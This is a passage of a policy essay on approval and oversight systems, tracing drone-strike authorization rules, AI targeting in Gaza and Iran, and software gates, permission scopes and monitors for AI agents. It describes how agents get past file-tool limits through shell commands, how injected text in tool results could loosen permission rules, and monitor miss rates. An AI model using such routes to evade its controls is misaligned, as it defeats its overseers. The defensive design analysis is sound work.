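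The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) put a similar system in writing under President Barack Obama. The president approved an operational plan, which had to state how long the authority would last. Officials then nominated individuals by name. The head of the agency responsible could approve a name only if all the other relevant department heads agreed and the president knew about it. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. A strike also required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

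Even these rules were a form of standing authorization, because approval covered a person rather than a particular strike. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), issued in President Donald Trump's first term, made the authorization much broader by letting one approval cover "a persistent campaign of direct action". A proposal had to state how often the force expected to strike, how long it wanted permission to last, and how far down the chain of command the power to approve would go. Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* explains that commanders in the field could then choose attacks within those broad principles.

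President Joe Biden returned to approving targets by name in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, each approval lasted until the next annual review. Trump rescinded that memorandum on January 30, 2025, and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that further eased the limits on commanders.

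| Rules | What one approval can cover | When the agency reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One named person, or certain other targets under an approved plan | Within 48 hours of each operation |
| 2017, restored in 2025 | A whole campaign | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when it seeks a new approval |
| 2022 | One named person until the next annual review, with exceptions | At once, then within 48 hours and seven days |

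As each approval came to cover more, so did each report. Under the 2017 rules, the White House might receive its required written account of a year-long campaign only after the campaign had ended, too late to correct a mistake made in the first month. If the ministry lets approvals cover more, it should ask for reports more often.

The 2017 rules kept the near-certainty test for civilians but allowed exceptions. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* notes that they also dropped the requirement that a target pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and lowered how sure the force had to be that the target was present. Any comparison of the periods therefore reflects several changes at once.

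None of these rules restrained the president, because every version let the president depart from it. Under the 2013 version, a department head who objected could only send the case up to the president. The public couldn't check the rules either, because the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had to sue to get each version released. This kind of central approval controls officers, but the ministry's quorum has to control the minister as well. A leader who gives officers more freedom to attack can at the same time remove the people who might object. CBS News also reports that Hegseth had just removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying that he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief".

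### Pakistan after the rules became stricter

The best evidence on the stricter rules comes from Pakistan. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, looked for a sudden change in the monthly number of civilians that US drones killed there. They found one about two years before Obama announced the 2013 policy. Officials told them that the near-certainty standard took effect in practice at about that time. They estimate that the standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike, and about 320 in all.

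*Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*, a Brookings article on the same research, gives the counts. Before the break, 263 strikes caused 607 civilian casualties, or 2.3 per strike. Afterward, 167 strikes caused 90 such casualties, or about 0.5 per strike. The share of the dead who were the intended targets rose from under 70% to 95%.

The count per strike is more informative than the total, because the total would have fallen anyway as the campaign shrank. But comparing the months just before and after a break can't separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of anything else that changed around then. In May 2011, for example, US commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, and relations between the two governments deteriorated sharply. Raman and colleagues doubt that conditions in Pakistan or a change of targets explains the result, and their interviews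 support that view, but the exact size of the effect is less certain than the estimate suggests.

The contrast is even larger when comparing strikes before and after Obama's speech in May 2013. The journalist Bennett-Jones cites 371 strikes before the speech that killed between 416 and 953 civilians, and 42 after it that killed between zero and six. This comparison overstates the speech's effect because improvements had begun two years earlier.

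Officials apparently became more careful long before the published policy changed. This matters to anyone who designs or audits an approval system, because officials could also become less careful without the published policy showing it. An auditor who compared only the written rules would have missed the most important date, which is when officials' behavior changed.

### Somalia after the rules became looser

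In Somalia, US strikes fell under Biden and then rose to a record:

| Period | US strikes | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 219 | 55 |
| Biden's term | 48 | 12 |
| 2025 | 124 | 124 |
| 2026, to November 29 | 104 | 114 |

The first figure is a count by the research institute New America, reported in Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). The second is from Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The last two are official US totals, reported in Sampson's *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026) and DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Groups count differently. Long War Journal, for example, puts the 2025 total at 132.

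Some of the rise came from the fighting itself. In 2025, forces from Puntland, a region in the northeast, launched an offensive against the local branch of the Islamic State, and US aircraft supported them. Of the 132 strikes Long War Journal counted, at least 77 targeted that branch. Subtracting those 77 leaves 55, still more than in Biden's whole term. But nearly all the others targeted al-Shabaab, the larger armed group, which was also retaking territory. That could have led to more strikes under any rules.

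The looser rules and the rise in strikes may also have a common cause. A president who wants more strikes can both relax the rules and order more strikes. Seven approvers who knew the president wanted a bigger campaign might well have approved one. The looser rules probably contributed to the rise, since officials say the rules sped up decisions and widened the choice of targets, but nobody can say how much they contributed.

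The 2022 memorandum is an even weaker test, because it mostly made permanent the temporary limits Biden had imposed after taking office. US forces struck 16 times in 2022, 18 times in 2023 and ten times in 2024, so the memorandum made no obvious difference.

Civilian deaths are harder to compare. New America estimates that the 219 strikes of Trump's first term killed between six and 31 civilians, or one for every seven to 37 strikes. That is a far lower rate than in Pakistan before 2011, even though the 2017 rules were looser than Obama's. Differences between the two campaigns probably affected the rate more than the rules did.

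US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so no official figure exists for the latest period. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found that strikes at Jamaame that November killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. One case doesn't establish a rate. The United States gave its commanders more freedom and then published less of the information needed to judge how they used it. The ministry's approvers should insist on more disclosure when they widen standing authority.

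### Ways around the strict rules

The strict 2013 rules applied to fewer strikes than they seemed to, because they covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", and the president decided which places those were. In 2016 the Obama administration gave that label to Surt, a Libyan city that the Islamic State had seized. By the time Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* described the change, US aircraft had carried out 420 strikes there since August, nearly nine times as many as in Somalia during Biden's four years. In 2017 the Trump administration gave southern Somalia the same label for 180 days, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, months before the new rules replaced Obama's.

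The self-defense exception was another way around the rules. Troops have to be able to defend themselves without White House approval, but the exception also covered defending partner forces, which Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* calls a significant loophole. It says the Pentagon labeled strikes in Somalia defensive so freely that officials found it hard to tell whether US aircraft were protecting partners or acting as Somalia's air force. A former official described such strikes as "close air support without authorization".

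The exception then helped widen the main authorization. At first the Obama administration struck only a few members of al-Shabaab who also belonged to Al Qaeda. After the Pentagon began regularly striking ordinary fighters in the name of defense, the administration decided that the 2001 authorization covered the whole group. Biden's memorandum kept the exception for partners. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* predicted that the memorandum would hardly change what US forces did in Somalia.

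The ministry should expect its own officials to do the same. If ordinary passport cancellations need a quorum and one-day emergency blocks do not, some officials will start labeling ordinary cases as emergencies. The approvers should watch the share of actions that go through each exception. If emergency blocks rise from 2% of all passport actions to 30%, the ministry has in practice changed its approval rules without amending them.

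### Israel's order of October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel from Gaza. The Israeli military loosened its rules for strikes the same day, according to a December 2024 New York Times investigation. As the Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarizes it, mid-ranking officers could now risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of military targets. They could hit ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbors, instead of waiting until the men were alone outside. The military also dropped its daily cap on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. A few times, the high command approved strikes it knew might kill as many as 100 civilians.

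The military acknowledged that the rules had changed after October 7 and said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. The Times also reported that the military tightened the rules in November 2023. It halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but the rules stayed looser than before the war.

The order changed the rank of the approver, the limit for each strike and the kinds of target, and it removed the daily limit. Removing the daily limit is probably the most relevant change for an approval system. Without it, 50 strikes could put 1,000 civilians at risk in a day while every officer stayed within the limit of 20 per strike. The law of war requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. A daily limit can't replace that judgment,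 but with one, someone senior has to consider the combined harm expected from all the strikes.

A fixed allowance is also dangerous because an officer may treat it as permission. If the limit is 20 deaths for any fighter, the officer may stop asking whether killing this particular fighter is worth the lives of 20 other people.

In October 2023, the conflict monitor Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere in the world, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Those strikes alone killed more than 2,000 people. The order probably contributed to the deaths, because it expressly allowed attacks that earlier rules would have stopped or referred to a higher-ranking officer. But no one can know how many people would have died under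 the old rules. Israel was bombing a crowded territory intensely and would probably have killed many civilians even if it had kept those rules.

### Approving Lavender's lists

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that estimated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He interviewed six intelligence officers, who said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

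The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what the system did, but perhaps less over the review, because a tired officer can finish an independent examination in 20 seconds even when regulations require one.

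If the officers' account is right, the sample of 400 names was large enough to estimate the 10% error rate to within about three percentage points. The problem was how the army used the result. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there. That rate is far too high for a list of people to kill, though it might be tolerable for permit renewals that the ministry can correct the next day.

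The 20-second check could have caught few, if any, of those errors, because nearly all the people listed by mistake would also have been men. Twenty seconds is four times the minimum that ARI wants Congress to require for autonomous weapons, but even an hour would not have helped an officer who checked only the target's sex. Reviewers needed to see the evidence that tied a particular man to an armed group, and to know the usual errors in such evidence. For example, a militant's old phone might now belong to a cousin.

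The approval also meant that officers, who had previously needed reasons to put a name on the list, now had 20 seconds to find a reason to take it off. The ministry would make the same change if it let an AI reviewer's verdict stand unless an approver objected.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States used AI to select targets on a still larger scale in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combined satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could have the system list targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, in order of importance, and that it also suggested which unit should attack and with which weapons. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within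 minutes.

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Officials said people stayed in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how a commander could identify a target and then choose how to attack it by clicking on a screen. Human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

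These statements leave out how the military grouped its approvals. An officer might have approved each target individually, signed a list of targets, or authorized attacks on every missile battery in a province. All three fit the claim that a human made the decision. Maven's sorted lists would make batch approval easy, but that isn't evidence that it happened. Congress or an inspector general could find out by asking how many targets each approval covered and how long the approver spent on it.

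The pace alone doesn't prove the reviews were careless. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour of human work, 100 people could finish in ten hours. Staff had also probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Later lists are more worrying, because Maven could produce them in minutes and staff didn't have months to prepare.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 170 people died, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base.

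Accounts of the cause differ. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the building had long ago become a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed "human error in wartime". Newsweek cites officials who also mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

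These explanations can all be partly true. A person may have failed to update a map years ago, software may have put the building on a list, and an officer may have trusted the list. Approving each target separately might not have saved the school, because two or three officers looking at the same map would all have seen a military building. An officer who asked when anyone had last checked the site would have had a better chance of catching the error.

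The ministry can raise that question automatically by showing, beside each item, the date when someone last confirmed the deciding fact. It should remove any item with old evidence from the batch until someone checks it again. If staff did warn about the school, as Newsweek's sources suggest, the warning needed to reach someone who could take the target off the list. In the ministry, any single approver can remove an item.

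### How far these cases apply to AI agents

Most of this history involves no AI agents. Eisenhower's commanders and the officers who ran the strikes in Pakistan and Somalia could reconsider, ask a lawyer, or refuse. In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets, but people still gave the orders. None of these cases shows what happens when an agent both proposes an action and carries it out.

The number of proposed strikes in Somalia was also manageable. Even in 2025, US forces struck about once every three days, so senior officials had time to consider every strike. The government gave commanders wider authority because it wanted faster and freer action, not because approvers had run out of time. Somalia is therefore a poor guide to approval fatigue, but it shows that leaders may loosen approval even when they could easily keep it strict.

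The wars in Gaza and Iran combined AI with large numbers of targets, but both were also intense, and in Gaza the permitted civilian harm rose at the start. Nobody has a comparison case in which human analysts did the work of AI in the same war under the same limits. Without AI, analysts might have made fewer mistakes per target, or made more but reached fewer targets. Old maps and an allowance of 20 civilians can lead to deaths whether or not AI is used.

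Governments report strikes, and sometimes deaths, but not how many proposed strikes their approvers refused, which is the most useful missing number. If the seven approvers of 2012 refused one proposal in three, their review had a large effect. If they refused one in 200, the fall in civilian deaths probably had another cause, such as better intelligence or more careful proposals. A ministry that records its refusals from the first day will know more about its own approvals than it can learn from these cases.

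### The case for wider authority

Defenders of wider authority first argue that it lets forces act faster. The War Zone's *Rapid strike on smuggling ship off Africa highlights increased authorities* describes a US attack on a vessel that, according to the military, was carrying advanced weapons to al-Shabaab. Officials said they could act so quickly because local commanders had more authority than before. A ship can reach port while seven people in different time zones read a file. Commanders also know the area better than officials in Washington, and they answer for the soldiers who die if an enemy gets away.

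Caution can also lead to deaths. According to the Brookings article, General Stanley McChrystal urged US troops in Afghanistan to show "courageous restraint", which saved civilians but led to more American casualties. A policy analyst whom the researchers interviewed thought Obama's standard had caused "missed opportunities" to strike terrorists. Israel could also argue that it had just suffered a devastating attack from an enemy that operated among civilians, and that sending every strike to senior commanders for approval would have given fighters time to escape.

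Strict but unworkable rules may also be worse than looser ones that people follow. If forces keep calling attacks "defensive" to avoid asking the White House, the rules protect few people and officers learn to mislabel what they do. Openly authorizing a campaign, with a stated purpose and end date, would at least let others see what the force is doing.

Lushenko replies in *How to avoid civilian casualties during drone strikes* that reducing civilian deaths from US counterterrorism strikes involves no such trade-off with military necessity. That goes further than the evidence from Pakistan, which covers civilian deaths and precision but not the attacks that surviving terrorists later carried out. The Brookings article is more careful, accepting that missed opportunities are hard to confirm and seeing a benefit in making officials prove them. An approval system could collect that proof by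 recording every action that approval delays made too late, and what was lost as a result.

The need for speed is a good reason to let a commander decide about a ship that will reach port tonight, but not to remove a daily limit on civilian harm or put off reports until a campaign ends, because a computer can keep a running total without delaying anyone. The senior Pentagon official who explained the 2025 change to CBS News accepted that faster action against terrorist groups would come with a higher risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. A government that accepts that risk has more reason to limit how much can go wrong before the next review.

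The 2017 rules already contain most of what this requires, because each proposal has to state the expected tempo of strikes. The approvers could turn that forecast into a limit. If a proposal for Somalia had forecast 20 strikes a year, commanders could have launched the first 20 of 2025 as quickly as they liked but would have needed a new approval before the 21st.

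## Tying an approval to the exact action in software

A limit of 20 strikes, or of ten passport blocks a day, works only if something stops any action beyond it. People lose count, and an AI agent that has read the limit in its instructions may ignore it. The ministry can instead put a small program, a *gate*, between its agents and its databases. Agents can't reach the passport system except through the gate, which carries out an action only if it matches an approval.

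Claude Code separates rules from instructions in the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program itself enforces permission rules, while instructions to the model affect only what the model tries to do.

### One request from proposal to execution

Suppose an agent proposes to cancel passport 4471, which its holder has reported stolen. The gate saves an exact copy of the request and calculates a *hash* of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It shows the approvers the saved copy, not the agent's description of it. Two of the three sign, and the gate stores this approval:

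| Part of the approval | Entry | What the gate will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Cancel a passport | A border alert instead |
| Target | Passport 4471 | Any other passport |
| Arguments | Permanent; reason "stolen" | A different reason |
| Who may use it | The passport agent, in its current session | Another agent that finds the approval |
| Approvers | The two who signed | A request with only one valid signature |
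| Expiry | 5 p.m. tomorrow | A cancellation next month |
| Uses | One | A second cancellation after the ministry restores the passport |
| Condition | The theft report is still open | A cancellation after the holder has found the passport |

When the agent is ready to act, it sends the request again, and the gate compares every part with the stored approval. If the agent has changed 4471 to 4417, the hash no longer matches. If the holder has found the passport and withdrawn the report, the hash still matches because the request is unchanged, and the gate rejects the request only because the condition is no longer met.

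The gate then has to mark the approval as used and cancel the passport in a single step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could use the same approval at the same moment. If the connection fails halfway, the gate should check whether the cancellation went through before it allows another attempt.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar design for programming agents. Each approval names the person who gave it, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and an expiry time, and a program checks these details again just before the action runs. A secret key prevents forgery, so the agent must not be able to read the key. The ministry would need to add a use count to each approval.

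A standing authorization can use the same record, with lists and limits in place of single values. For the smuggling authorization, the passport number must appear in a current court order, and the gate allows up to ten new blocks a day and 250 in total. All the agents must share one counter. If the total is 249 and two agents request a block at the same instant, the gate might read the total for both before updating it, allowing both blocks and bringing the total to 251. To prevent this, the gate should reserve a place under the limit before it acts and release it if the action fails.

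### What one approval covers in current products

Most agent products tie approvals to actions much more loosely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares 21 of them as of April 2026. Its findings give roughly this scale:

| Level | Examples | Equivalent in the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Single command or call | Manus, Windsurf, ChatGPT Actions | Cancel passport 4471 |
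| Plan | Devin, which also asks for a review of the finished code | Investigate this stolen-passport ring in these six steps |
| Session | Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions | Use the passport system until the agent finishes today's work |
| Always | "Always allow" in Claude Code and Manus | Cancel passports from now on |

A program can check whether a single call exactly matches its approval. A plan in ordinary language is harder to enforce, because the gate can't easily determine whether "check the applicant's background" covers a search of bank records. If the ministry wants approval of a plan to bind the agent, someone has to translate each step into actions and targets that the gate can check.

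Permissions in most of these products only grow. Each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and only two products in the survey, Cursor and OpenClaw, support any narrowing. None of the 21 shows users how far their permissions have widened during a session. The gate could easily do this, for example with a weekly notice to approvers that the agents may now take 14 kinds of action without asking, up from nine in June.

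An agent can ask for approval less often without having its permissions widened as much. One way is to run it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where it can work freely and needs approval only to reach outside. The survey cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Another way is to ask only about risky actions. A research system called RTBAS did this and stopped every targeted attack in its tests while losing 2% of the agent's usefulness, but as of April no product had adopted it. The survey also found no product that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but it predates August, when Claude Code made its AI reviewer the default on many plans.

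### Reusing an approval within stated bounds

The gate could also let one approval cover later, similar actions, if it has an exact test of what counts as similar. Conleash, a program built by Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) in *Options, Not Clicks*, does this. It describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as read, write or delete. A new action goes ahead without a prompt only if all four parts fall within an earlier approval.

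Suppose a user has let an agent read files in a sales folder. The agent can then read another ordinary file there without asking. Conleash prompts the user again if the agent tries to delete a file, because the approval covers only reading, or to search the user's home folder, because that goes beyond the sales folder. The prompt offers several choices of how far to extend the permission.

Users can also state bans in ordinary words, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers. Conleash turns these into rules that no later approval can override. It tracks sensitive data even when its form changes, so an agent that compresses a private file and emails the archive still breaks the ban. In a study with 16 people, it handled 45 of 48 such bans correctly but failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos".

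Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents had gone beyond an earlier approval 291 times. Conleash flagged 278 of these. An ordinary "always allow" for the same tool flagged none, since it checks only which tool the agent is using. Claude Code's auto mode flagged six, but it checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the user has approved something like it. The researchers used Conleash's own definition of a boundary to decide which actions went beyond an approval, which favors Conleash.

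A language model translates each action into the four parts, and a mistake in translation can hide a real difference between actions. Conleash also can't express time limits such as "allow for today", and none of its four parts limits how many times an action can be repeated, so an agent with permission to read a union's folder could read all 12,000 members' records, one at a time. The ministry would still need expiry times and shared counters.

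*Progent* (2025) uses rules that allow or forbid each tool call depending on its arguments. A rule can also specify what happens instead when a call is forbidden. For instance, the gate could allow "block a passport" if the passport number is in a court order and the block lasts no more than 14 days, and send every other request to the quorum. A model can also update the rules during the task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's results could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The ministry could let a model tighten rules by itself but require the quorum's approval to loosen them.

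Rules written in advance seem a better fit for standing authorizations, because the approvers can read and test the whole text before signing. Bounds that widen with each approval suit a person working on their own files. Even there, people often grant too much or too little, as Wu, Yang and colleagues found with 205 participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

### Why permission to run Python is permission for anything

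All these checks become useless if the approved action is "run a Python program". A Python program can delete files, send email, change a database or start other programs, so a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" doesn't limit what the command can do. Forbidding the usual delete command doesn't help, because Python can delete files without it.

Anthropic's auto mode sets such rules aside because they would let commands skip the AI reviewer. It does the same with rules for other languages, such as Ruby, and for package-manager commands that run scripts, according to an Anthropic engineering post. The company describes its list of these rules as a best effort, so the list may omit some equally broad permissions.

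The ministry will face the same problem with more ordinary action names. Approval to "run a database query" might cover a query that changes every record, and approval to "run the monthly report" might cover whatever program the agent wrote this morning. A safer approval identifies one program by its hash, lists the records it may read and change, and requires it to run in a sandbox with access to nothing else. If the agent edits the program, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. The approval must also specify the exact contents of any other files the program loads, or the agent could edit those instead.

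Where possible, the ministry should avoid general tools. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's guidance for engineers, recommends building systems from small operations that each do one thing. If an agent can only call "block passport N for D days", the gate has just two values to check.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Even a narrow command can be a poor guide to what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a prompt in which the programming agent Codex asked for approval to run a dense passage of shell code that only changed the word "hello" to "replaced" in one file. The prompt also included an option to skip future approvals for that editing command, on the basis of one harmless use.

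A command can have many effects, and different commands can have the same one. In 77 of the study's 290 reports, agents could get around limits on their file tools by running shell commands. In 52, a filter failed because it judged commands by their text, and an approver who reads the text has the same difficulty.

The researchers propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files that the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed, which is much easier to judge than the commands. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS requires the user's permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can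 undo a leak.

The ministry could stage changes to its records in the same way. The approvers would see that a set of changes stops 250 people from traveling, two of whom are now abroad, and the changes would take effect only after the approvers sign. But an arrest or an email to a foreign government can't be staged this way, so the gate has to predict its effect, and the prediction may be wrong.

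Wang identifies a related weakness in checks like the one on passport 4471. An approved command can set off other programs, so its effect can be larger than the approver expected even when every part of the approval matches. In the ministry, cancelling a passport might automatically send the holder's name to other countries. The gate's designers have to trace these consequences once for each kind of action and show them to the approvers.

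### Stating the combined effect

Other effects depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, tested whether a better display helps people notice these effects. The display, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action about to run, and states the combined effect just above the decision buttons. The reader can open the record of each earlier step behind that statement. The display leaves the reader to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

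The 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, made 960 decisions:

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
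| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Compared with showing the full log, stating the combined effect reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, the statement has about a 90% chance of having helped at all. This is a good reason to include the statement, especially since people also decided about five seconds faster, but the ministry shouldn't count on the full 7.9-point reduction.

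The statement seemed most useful when there was a lot to read. In workflows of 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. These groups are small, but the failure is worrying because the tracking of the rally stewards was such a chain. The researchers suggest showing these chains as a diagram or one step at a time.

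They also gave people only correct statements. If the software confidently misdescribed an effect, approvers might believe it and stop reading the log. Nobody has yet tested how often they would notice the error.

### The monitor behind the display

In real use, a program has to work out the combined effect. The paper's monitor records what the agent does and where the data in each file came from. If the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, the report inherits their history, even under a new name. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when part of the record is missing, so that a gap isn't treated as safe.

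The monitor recognized 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and marked six as unknown. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions and marked two as unknown. The researchers then let it block every action it flagged or marked as unknown, without asking anyone. Across two small AI models, attack runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 110 of 240 to 13, and completed harmless tasks fell from 214 of 240 to 206.

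Most of the monitor's catches depended on its memory. In one set of 80 cases where the harm depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69, compared with 48 without the family trees and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When it checked actions without the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for knowing what the user has forbidden.

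The monitor also did worse when part of the record was missing. It caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A ministry whose older databases don't log what agents do in them would probably have similar problems.

False alarms would be a larger problem in the ministry than in the experiment, where half the cases were harmful. If ten of the day's 10,000 proposals are harmful, the same error rates would produce about 580 false flags and unknowns, and catch about nine of the harmful ones. At two minutes apiece, reviewing these would take each approver more than 19 hours. If the monitor checked only the 100 or so consequential actions, it would raise about six of them. It makes sense to run it on those actions first, and to send unknowns to the approvers with a note of what is missing.

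### Two people and a time limit

Large computing companies already use gates to control their own staff. Google Cloud says that Google's employees have no access to its systems by default. Any access they get is temporary and limited to what their job requires, and they can't see customer data unless another person approves the request.

Google's engineering guidance describes how this works for commands that manage its systems. Staff and automated programs send the commands to a *proxy*, a go-between that checks permissions before passing each command on. The proxy logs everything and can require a second person's approval for a request, which Google calls *multi-party authorization*. The most important feature for the ministry's gate is that Google's systems accept these commands only from the proxy, so nobody can avoid the check by contacting the systems directly.

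Google Cloud offers its customers similar tools. They can let an agent hold special powers only during tasks that need them, and they can require a second approver before anyone receives such powers. The documentation also suggests letting an agent or another automated account approve requests by checking that each has a matching work ticket. This is a reasonable check on paperwork, but in the ministry an agent working for the minister might have written the ticket, so such an approver shouldn't count toward the quorum.

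Temporary access for a whole session is still much broader than approval of one operation. Two approvers who sign "block passport 4471" have decided on that specific action, whereas signing "the agent may use the passport system until 3 p.m." authorizes everything the agent does in that system until then, without the approvers having seen any of it.

It may be hard to reconstruct afterward what happened in an open-ended session. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry recording that someone opened one doesn't meaningfully show what they did. A knowledgeable insider can evade many session-recording tools, and even a complete recording can be difficult to follow. With small operations, the log can record that a particular agent blocked passport 4471 for one day, and which two people agreed to it.

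People sometimes need the broader kind of access in an emergency. Google's engineers call this *breakglass*, after fire alarms behind glass, and it bypasses the authorization system completely. Barrett and colleagues want it to stay rare, and treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that engineers should build a safer operation for it. The ministry could also limit emergency sessions, for example by ending them after an hour or 50 actions, whichever comes first, and never allowing permanent cancellations.

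### What the gate can't guarantee

The gate enforces the rules as written, including any mistakes. If an official types 100 blocks a day instead of ten, the gate will allow 100. It can confirm that a court order names a person, but not that the judge was honest. If the approvers meant to exclude journalists but didn't write a rule for it, the gate can't enforce that. The gate may also have faults of its own. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found none with formally verified enforcement, meaning a mathematical proof that the program applies its rules correctly. Such a proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the rules match what the approvers wanted.

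The gate's administrators are a bigger worry, because they could rewrite a rule, reset a counter or copy the secret key. Anthropic says that a rule forbidding a tool in Claude Code holds in every permission mode, but a person who can edit the settings can delete the rule. To limit this risk in its own software, Google uses a system that Google Cloud describes as designed so that no employee acting alone can affect user data without proper authorization, even indirectly by changing code or configuration. The ministry should likewise require the quorum's approval for any change to the gate's rules, counters or software.

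That stops a rogue administrator, but perhaps not a minister who can give orders to all the administrators. One defense is for each approver to keep a personal signing key on a device the ministry doesn't control. The passport system would then check the two signatures itself before accepting a cancellation. Someone who took over the gate could still block every action, but couldn't forge an approval.

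The minister could then order the staff who run the passport database to change a record by hand. If the border computers also checked the signatures, they would reject the altered record, and the minister would have to persuade the people who run those computers as well.

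## Auditing an approval system

Even if the gate works and nobody has forged a signature, the approvers may have stopped deciding on anything important. To find out, an inspector, a court or a legislative committee can ask of each consequential action whether two approvers decided on the action itself, on a list that included it, or only on a description that it later fitted.

### Starting from the actions

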